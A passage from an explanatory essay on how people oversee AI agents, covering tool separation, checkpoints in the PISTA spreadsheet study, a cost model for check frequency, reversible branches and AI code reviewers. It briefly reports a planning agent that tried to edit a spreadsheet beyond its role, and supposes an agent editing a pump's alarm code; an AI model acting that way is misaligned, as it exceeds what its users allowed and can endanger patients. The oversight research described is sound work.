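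Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent limits permissions more dependably. In early trials, a single agent was instructed to both plan and carry out the work, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. The team replaced it with two agents and gave the planning agent no tool for editing spreadsheets. The other agent takes over only when the user clicks a button to execute the plan. Because the click changes which tools are available, it changes later behaviour regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. All 24 participants used this version, but the researchers didn't count attempts to exceed permissions, so the study doesn't show how much the separation helped.

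Removing tools can't prevent every unwanted action, because the same tool can have good and bad uses. An agent that can edit the pump's code to add a screen can probably also edit the code for its alarms. The hospital could lock the alarm files, but only if someone there thinks to do so. Stating permissions in words is most useful for actions nobody thought to block. Plover has a panel that summarises what the agent has inferred about the user's intentions and updates when the plan changes. A similar panel could list what the agent has inferred it is allowed to do. Plover's evaluation didn't test whether ordinary users would notice a mistake in such a summary.

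### When there is too much to check

The main objection to all this is that an agent can do more in an afternoon than a person can check in a week. The person can check a plan or a list of permissions instead, much as a nurse checks a pump's few settings. But an agent can revise its plan, store new memories and meet unexpected obstacles during a run, so what the person approved at the start may no longer match what the agent is doing by the end.

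One way to help people correct an agent is to have it stop at checkpoints. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA that pauses when it changes data or makes a decision that later steps depend on. At each pause, it shows the formula it used and the cells it affected. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. They completed 53 per cent of the subtasks with PISTA and 50 per cent with the ordinary agent, so the pauses made little difference to the result. But with PISTA, people explained more fully what the agent had done, and their instructions for correcting it were less than half as long. There was also a hint of complacency, as one participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

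A simple model shows how checkpoints scale. Suppose a check takes a person *c* minutes, each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and redoing a step costs *w* minutes. If the agent stops every *k* steps, an error spoils about *k*/2 steps on average before someone finds it. The cost per step is

*c*/*k* + *p* × *w* × *k*/2,

which is lowest when *k* is the square root of 2*c*/(*p* × *w*). With two-minute checks, one error in 100 steps and one minute to redo a step, the agent should stop every 20 steps. If it becomes 100 times more reliable, it should stop every 200 steps. Checks become only ten times rarer, so if people respond by giving it jobs 100 times as long, each job needs ten times as many checks.

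The model assumes that people catch every error at a checkpoint and that the agent can redo the work. A payment or a change to a working pump needs a check beforehand, however reliable the agent is.

Summaries can shorten each check of an agent's work. Tempo's summaries helped people follow its conclusions, and people could still open the screenshots when something looked wrong. A summary with no link to a record of the work is riskier, because the agent may leave out an important step. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for watching and steering many long-running agents at once. Its small user study suggests that the interface makes the agents' work easier to observe, but the researchers have not yet tested people steering agents live.

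Making actions reversible makes a missed mistake less harmful. In a trial of an earlier version of PISTA, five of eight people hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict the effect on later steps. When a correction affects later steps, the final version keeps the original work and starts a new branch, so people can compare the two. Fifteen of 16 participants used the branches. But some consequences, such as a leaked patient record, can't be undone.

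The remaining option is to have other AI systems do the checking, as the company with 802 developers increasingly did. This handles volume better than any of the other measures, but it leaves people with the task of checking the AI's comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether AI review comments were valid. The study found no sign that AI review had freed people from their difficulties with volume, though those difficulties may be why they had started using it.

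An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. It can judge the work only against the requirements it has. It may find a calculation error in the hospital's new screen within seconds, but if nobody has recorded that nurses need to see the doses they gave by hand, it has no basis for flagging that those doses are missing.
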